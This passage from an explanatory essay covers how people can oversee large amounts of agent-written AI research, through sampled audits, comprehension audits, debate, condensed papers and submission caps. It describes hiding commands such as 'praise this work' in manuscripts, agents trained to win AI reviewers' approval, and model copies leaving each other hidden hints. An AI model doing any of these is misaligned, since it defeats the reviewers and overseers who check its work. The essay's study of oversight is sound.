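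A third is a better result than it may sound, because these bugs had already got past the engineers and every other check, so they were probably harder to find than most. The result suggests that the tool catches things people miss. It doesn't show how many false alarms the tool raises, and checking too many of them would use up the time the tool was meant to save. Anthropic credits the code to its own engineers, so the test is also weak evidence about whether Claude can find faults in code that Claude wrote.

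### Fooling the reviewer

A research agent might try to get a bad paper past an AI reviewer. One crude method is to hide a command in the manuscript, such as "praise this work" in white text on a white page. Dolan lists such hidden commands among scholars' main worries about AI peer review. A reviewing system can remove hidden text, but it can't easily filter out arguments written to appeal to it.

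Agents could learn to write such arguments without setting out to deceive anyone. If developers reward an agent whenever an AI reviewer approves its papers, training will favour whatever the reviewer approves, including what it approves by mistake. Some respondents to the AAAI survey similarly worried that human authors might write to suit AI reviewers instead of improving the science.

King and Worthington propose that journals have authors run their paper through an official review prompt and submit the AI's review with a letter about any remaining disagreements. The public prompt would help authors improve their papers, but it would also let them practise against the AI reviewer. The editor could partly address this, as Turner describes, by getting a second AI review from a prompt that the journal keeps private. The private prompt works like the benchmark that Anthropic hid from its agents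 in August, and it stops working once authors can guess what is in it.

### Several reviewers with the same blind spots

AI reviews are cheap enough to run many times, which seems to solve the problem of missed errors. If a reviewer misses 36 per cent of errors and three reviewers miss them independently, all three will miss only

0.36³ ≈ 5 per cent

Copies of one model are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that half of the missed errors, 18 per cent of the total, are of a kind the model never notices, and that it misses the rest by chance. Each copy then misses 18/82, or about 22 per cent, of the errors it is able to notice. Three copies together miss

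0.18 + 0.82 × 0.22³ ≈ 19 per cent

and a hundred copies would still miss 18 per cent. Running a fourth copy would achieve almost nothing, while a human reviewer or a differently trained model might find some of the errors that all the copies miss.

Using models from different companies should help, but they train on much of the same text and may share some blind spots. PulseAugur, a site that publishes AI-generated summaries of research, describes a 2026 study of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as reviewers. The models did well on correctness and evidence, but their criticisms overlapped too much and they knew too little about narrow subfields. Overlap alone doesn't prove that reviewers share blind spots, since good reviewers should agree about obvious faults. A better test would be to plant errors and count the ones that every model misses.

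### Debate and research-length work

Researchers have also tested debate and other scalable oversight methods, sometimes with a weaker model in place of the human judge. The theory behind debate is that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally capable opponent is looking for its weak points.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested this with questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could read the story and quote from it, and a program checked that the quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they saw no debate. Judges became more accurate when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters, which suggests that in this setting it was easier to argue persuasively for the true answer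 than for the false one.

The advantage of debate is less clear when the judge can see everything the debaters see. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models as judges on tasks that also included mathematics, coding and logic. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On the other tasks, it was sometimes better and sometimes worse than letting the judge answer alone.

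This difference matters for reviewing AI research. A reviewer with no time to open a paper is in much the same position as a judge who can't read the story, so a debate with checked quotations from the code and logs might help. A reviewer who has read the paper but can't tell whether its conclusion applies to a stronger model has a problem closer to the tasks on which the results were mixed.

Oversight also gets harder as the gap in ability between judge and AI grows. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had weaker models try to oversee stronger ones in four games, and rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess. When the stronger model was 400 points ahead, the overseer succeeded 52 per cent of the time in debate and between 9 and 14 per cent in the other three games, one of which involved finding a hidden flaw in code.

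None of these experiments used a whole research project. The stories in the first ran to a few thousand words, whereas a reviewer of an agent's project may face a paper, its code and the logs of every run. Kulkarni tried something related on full-length work with Algorithmist, a system that designs algorithms with mathematical guarantees. Its reviewer agents challenge each draft on different points, such as whether the proof is sound and whether the code matches it. The system also found an error in a proof that other researchers had published in 2020 and demonstrated it with a three-item counterexample, which a person can check by hand without trusting the AI. Kulkarni says the panel of reviewers improves the work but can't guarantee that the proofs it approves are correct.

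The AAAI trial is the largest test of whether AI reviews help human judges with full papers. Among committee members, 47 per cent agreed that the AI review raised concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49 per cent agreed that it overlooked points a person would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said it changed their view of the paper. The survey can't show whether those changes were improvements, because nobody knew which papers were right. The planted-error exercise that Bowkis and colleagues propose would show this if the teams used complete projects instead of short passages.

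## How can a few people keep track of a large body of AI research?

A small team can use scores, proofs and AI reviewers for much of the checking, but people still have to decide what the results mean and whether to rely on them. The team can't read everything its agents produce, but it can audit a random sample, question the people who directed the work, read a condensed version, or make the agents produce less.

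### Auditing a random sample

Suppose that a share f of all finished work would fail a careful audit. One randomly chosen piece passes with probability 1 − f, and n pieces all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance d that the auditors find at least one failure is therefore

d = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Moving the terms around gives (1 − f)ⁿ = 1 − d, and taking logarithms gives the number of audits needed:

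n = ln(1 − d) / ln(1 − f)

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit and the auditors want a 99 per cent chance of finding a failure, they need ln 0.01 / ln 0.75 = 16.01 audits, which rounds up to 17. If 5 per cent would fail, they need 89.8, which rounds up to 90.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding a failure | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
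| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |

Seventeen audits are as informative about 50,000 pieces of work as about 500, because the formula does not include the total amount of work. Sampling can therefore still work as agents write faster every month.

A clean sample is weaker evidence than it may seem. If 5 per cent of the work is bad, 17 audits will find nothing 42 per cent of the time. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every failure they look at. If they miss half, a true failure rate of 25 per cent looks like 12.5 per cent, and they need 35 audits instead of 17 for the same chance of finding a failure.

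Random samples are still almost useless for finding a single disastrous piece of work, such as one harmful program hidden among the 1,601 from Anthropic's August experiment. To have a 99 per cent chance of including it, auditors would need to examine 1,585 of them. (The formula doesn't apply here, because it assumes a pool so large that removing a few pieces makes no difference.)

Auditors can find failures with fewer audits if they choose work that is more likely to be bad. Bodkin and colleagues suggest identifying it from records of how people worked with their agents, such as how precise their instructions were, how often they questioned a result and how long they spent reading. Suppose these signs pick out a fifth of the work that contains half of the failures. If 5 per cent of all the work is bad, the rate in that fifth is 12.5 per cent, and 35 audits there are about as likely to find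 at least one failure as 90 audits of work chosen at random. Auditing only suspicious work can't show how common failures are overall, so Bodkin and colleagues would still choose some of the work at random and report those results separately. Most of their proposed signs are untested. Bodkin and colleagues did measure the rate of human comments on code on GitHub, but they don't know whether a low rate predicts poor understanding.

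### Asking people to explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues would use such samples to check whether anyone still understands the research. In their "comprehension audits", independent auditors pick a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without help from AI. If they can't explain it, the company must hold back everything that depends on it until they can.

They define a piece of work by its purpose. It could be an experiment and its conclusions, or a change to how a company trains its models, and it may include hundreds of agent runs. Whoever directed the runs and accepted the results is responsible for all of them. By this definition, the August experiment might count as one piece of work. Its researchers would have to explain the monitors, the scoring and the winning methods, but probably not each of the 1,601 papers.

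The auditors first study the code, results and decision records without telling the team. They then call a meeting at short notice, so the team has no time to cram. For up to about 90 minutes, they ask open questions, such as why the team chose this design, how it can fail and how the team dealt with unexpected results. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or produce answers. They must say when an answer depends on something they learned after approving the work.

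The team needs to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and the process the team followed. It needs only good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. No single person has to know everything, but someone must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. If the meeting takes place, the auditors then give one of three grades.

| Outcome | Reason | Consequence |
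|---|---|---|
| Pass | Someone can answer adequately on every aspect the auditors examine | Work continues, perhaps with optional advice |
| Conditional pass | The gaps are in a less critical part, or an expert has left | A manager must close the gaps by a deadline |
| Failure | There is one critical gap, or a pattern of poor understanding in an important part | The company pauses every release that depends on the work, including internal use, until auditors confirm that the team understands it |
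| Unable to assess | The meeting does not happen in time | The same restrictions apply until it does |

After repeated failures, a unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal. The board relies mainly on the original meeting, because the team could study before a second one. Managers may not hold a bad result against individuals in performance reviews.

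The proposal asks for no more understanding of a model's internals than the field already has, so teams wouldn't fail just because nobody can fully explain how a large neural network works. Bodkin and colleagues argue against relying on AI reviewers instead, even though they could be cheaper, because nobody has shown AI review to be adequate on its own, and human approval means little if the person approving doesn't understand the system.

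Their answer on independence is weaker. An auditor who depends on an AI company for income or access has a reason to be lenient, and a company racing its competitors has a reason to weaken the rules. They would like governments to require audits and to stop companies from choosing their own auditors. Outside audits are largely voluntary, and few organisations have the expertise to do them.

The audits also test whether a team understands the research, not whether the research is correct. Under the proposed marking scheme, a mistake of scientific judgement does not count as a failure, though the auditors should mention it in their recommendations. A team could pass by explaining every detail of an honesty test, even if the test measured something other than honesty. The standard is also lower for findings than for code, although Bowkis and colleagues expect the worst errors in alignment research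 to occur in the step from a finding to a conclusion about a stronger model. A good auditor might still expose a bad inference by asking the team to justify it.

The audits could improve even the work that nobody audits, because researchers who might have to explain an agent's program have a reason to read it beforehand. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

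No AI company has tried a comprehension audit. Bodkin and colleagues propose a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits, which would have a 90 per cent chance of finding a failure if a tenth of the work would fail. They estimate the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. At roughly 45 auditor hours each, the 90 audits needed to detect a 5 per cent failure rate would take about two working years. They concede that if a pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work well or the auditors asked the wrong questions.

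### Condensing many papers into a few

Auditors who sample a body of research never see most of it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way for people to read about all of it, which they call "compactification". An agent would periodically write a few completely new papers that capture what the whole body of work has found. At two hours each, ten of these would take 20 hours to read, compared with 3,202 hours for the August papers.

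It is hard to know whether the new papers represent the old ones. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving the new papers to a second agent that has not seen the originals, and scoring them by how well it predicts the originals' conclusions. Developers could also train agents to raise this score. Asking an agent to pick out the most important papers would provide no such score.

The proposal is one paragraph in a list of research ideas, and people would still have to trust several things, including the original research. The score rewards predicting that research's conclusions whether or not they are true. If every paper makes the same false assumption, a condensed paper that repeats it will predict them very well.

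People must also trust that the score gives enough weight to rare results. Suppose that 1,000 papers test a safety method, and 990 find that it works while ten find that it fails on the most capable models. If a condensed paper reports only that the method works, the second agent can still predict 99 per cent of the conclusions correctly. Mentioning the ten failures would raise that figure by at most one percentage point, even though they might be the most important findings for a developer about to release a more capable model. Developers could give surprising results more weight, but somebody would have to decide which surprises matter.

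A high score does not guarantee that people will learn anything, either. The easiest way to predict 1,601 results is to look them up in a table, which would fit in one long paper and explain nothing. A better test might be to have the second agent predict the results of experiments that the writer had not seen, since a table would not help. The two agents also need to be different enough that one can't leave hints that only the other would notice. Two copies of the same model might do this without anyone planning it, just as an oracle could hide messages in the order of steps in a proof.

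Bowkis and colleagues expect that condensing a few thousand papers into a few will help with the safety assessment, because there will be fewer hidden links between them. But condensing doesn't remove an assumption that the originals share, so the new papers would have to state it explicitly for readers to question it.

Reviewers could check the accuracy of the condensed papers by drawing original papers at random and comparing each with what the condensed version implies. If the condensed version misrepresented 5 per cent of the originals, 90 comparisons would almost certainly reveal at least one case. Nobody has tested whether reviewers could make such comparisons reliably.

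### Limiting how much people submit

Theoretical computer science is trying to control the amount of research at its source. The 99-researcher committee of the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, changed the conference's rules for 2027 because of AI. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee explains that people can now write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why they matter. It feared that a flood of such papers would leave no time for proper discussion, and that some speakers would not be able to answer basic questions about their own results.

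Nobody may now be an author on more than five STOC submissions. Authors must put their names on their papers and make the papers public, so that they stand behind finished work. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. For each paper, an author must also record a private talk, usually 20 to 30 minutes long, explaining the main ideas. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them must present on screen. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* do not require reviewers to watch the talk, but allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

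STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more if it did nothing. In November 2026 STOC listed 1,665 submissions, or about 17 per committee member instead of eight.

The total has therefore doubled despite the cap, though nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. The cap limits how many papers each person can submit, but doesn't stop more people from submitting. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, tried to deal with this by limiting each author to 20 papers and anyone new to the field's main conferences to one. It still received about 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as the year before.

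The video may be more useful than the cap because it makes authors spend time on every paper. Watching all 1,665 talks would take nearly 700 hours, or seven hours for each committee member. Recording them takes authors much longer, especially those who don't yet understand their own paper. A video is an easier test than a comprehension audit because authors can rehearse it and nobody can ask follow-up questions. According to STOC's *Call for Papers*, authors will hear the committee's decisions on 1 February 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether the talks helped reviewers. FOCS, another leading theory conference, is still asking researchers how its own process should change. The *FOCS community survey*, by Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, closes in January.

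An AI company could impose a stricter cap than a conference can, because it controls how many agents it runs. It might allow each team of agents to submit its three best results a week. The agents would do the first round of selection, as STOC's authors do when they choose their five papers. But STOC's authors have reputations to protect, whereas people would have to trust the agents' judgement of which results matter. Reviewers would also see the three successes but not, say, a hundred failures, and could mistake luck for skill. To prevent this, the company would need a record of every attempt, like the papers that Anthropic's August system froze before each training run.

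### Should research wait until people understand it?

A company could also have its agents pause whenever people fall behind. The strongest reason to pause is that people might otherwise discover a mistake in a safety assessment too late to correct it. Pausing also keeps people able to judge the work, because researchers who follow it as it happens can notice when a new result contradicts an old one. If they fall a year behind, each new result may depend on dozens they have never read, and catching up gets harder every month.

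The strongest reason against waiting is that the AI systems the research is meant to make safe will keep getting more capable. Suppose that agents can develop a new safeguard in two months, people need another six to understand it, and a more capable model is due in four. If the company holds back the safeguard until people understand it but releases the model on schedule, the model will go out without the safeguard. Even an unreviewed safeguard with only a 70 per cent chance of working would be better than none.

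This argument depends on the model coming out on the same date either way. If the company would have held the model back without the safeguard, relying on an unreviewed safeguard means taking a 30 per cent chance of releasing a dangerous model that everyone believes is safe. Unreviewed research can therefore be a useful extra precaution, but it is a poor reason to release a model. A company could let agents explore freely and require human understanding only of the results its decisions depend on. Comprehension audits work roughly this way, because a failed audit delays the releases that rely on the audited work but doesn't affect other research.

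Slowing the development of more capable models would ease the conflict, since people would gain time without holding back alignment research. According to IFP, a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Anthropic's chief executive made a similar case that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to advance alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were too weak to deceive anyone seriously, so researchers would have had little to study.

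The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) argues that delay is most valuable once AI systems are highly capable, because moving too fast is then more dangerous and the systems can do more to help with alignment. One of its options would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for published safety research, leaving 5 per cent for making models more capable. This would slow capabilities without slowing alignment research, but the extra safety research would give reviewers more to read. Another option would let companies use a model for AI research only after a delay of perhaps nine months, which would give people time to study it first.

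In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits, and some would die as a result. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The AI Futures Project replies to the first point that a slowdown in the United States would also slow Chinese companies, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. It still expects competition to limit how far the United States can slow down alone. In an example based on figures it calls highly uncertain, strict rules that kept the country ahead of China would cut the risk of an AI takeover from 75 per cent to around 40 per cent.

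Anthropic's first step is much smaller. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate and wants companies to stop. Over six generations of models, the waiting periods would add up to 84 days. Each would also leave little time to examine the research behind the new model. Ten auditors working full time for two weeks would have 800 hours, enough for about 17 comprehension audits if each took the time Bodkin and colleagues estimate. The auditors would almost certainly discover the problem if nobody understood a quarter of the work, but they would have a 42 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong if the figure were 5 per cent.
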